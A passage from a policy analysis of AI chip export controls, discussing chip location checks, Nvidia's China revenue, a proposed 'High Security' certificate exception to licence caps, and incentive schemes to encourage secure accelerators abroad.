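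There is little evidence of lost sales from location checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, has stopped selling its licensed H200 there, and tells investors to expect no Chinese revenue. These figures reflect export limits and politics much more than tracking, so they can't show how many buyers a location check would deter. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the growth of a rival's own chip industry, while very lenient ones allow persistent evasion. The model concerns export controls in general and describes incentives, not actual orders.

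However, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign cloud companies in November 2026, which suggests that it considered the likely loss of business bearable. But it announced this days before its chief executive faced hostile senators, so the decision may have had more to do with Congress than with customers. Orders from those cloud companies over the next year will be the first real test of how much business Nvidia loses, and Commerce should ask it for the figures.

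In the meantime, governments can make secure chips easier to buy instead of only banning insecure ones. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes changing an exception that let a company in certain countries import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. The limit would fall to 200 in places with a high risk of diversion, but stay at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate.

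A chip maker would apply once for each chip model and would have to prove that the security works. Starting 60 days after the rule was published, a model could qualify if it let officials verify the location of its chips. Starting at ten months, it could also qualify if its chips lost much of their performance after being diverted. Either way, the protection would have to resist or reveal tampering and be costly to bypass, for instance because the cost rises with the number of chips. The cost requirement is the right one because it rules out the cheap, repeatable attacks that make large-scale smuggling profitable.

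His precedent is a 2016 BIS rule that exempted sensitive data from ordinary export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. The result is encouraging, since all the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard, and some advertise this. But the precedent is limited because strong encryption was already a mature product, whereas nobody has published an independent attack test of chip location, and sixty days would not be enough time for one.

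The lower cap would also add little to a smuggler's costs. To collect 10,000 chips in a year, a smuggler would need six shell companies under a limit of 1,700 and 50 under a limit of 200. Burga says that a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars. At $3,000 each, 50 would cost $150,000, a trivial amount compared with $300 million worth of chips. The lower cap would help mainly because 50 purchases give officials more chances to notice something odd. The figures also belong to a tiered export rule from January 2025, which Commerce said in May 2025 it would rescind, so anyone reviving the idea would need new ones.

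CNAS has suggested similar rewards, called advance export market commitments. The government would promise chip makers access to certain markets if they built in specified security features, which would fund the research without public money. CNAS (2024) later argued that such features would allow narrower export limits and reduce the risk of supply chains moving away from American chips. CNAS listed easier licensing for lower-risk Chinese customers as a possible reward, while Burga excludes China and Russia because a determined state could get around any of the mechanisms, a view the seizure case supports.

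Burga considers a mandate reasonable for timed location checks, which use functions that advanced chips already have, but prefers rewards for features that still need years of research. The Act could accommodate both. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a version in which the Secretary of Commerce may recommend changes to export rules based on how well companies have complied.

Rewards are especially useful for accelerators already abroad, because Commerce's power to order a retrofit there looks doubtful. The operator of the example fleet will probably want another 10,000 chips around the end of 2029. Commerce could promise a faster decision on the licence for those chips if the present fleet has passed a year of timed checks and at least one surprise inspection. The offer would not influence a shell company with no plans for a second order, so Commerce would still need deposits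 from such buyers.
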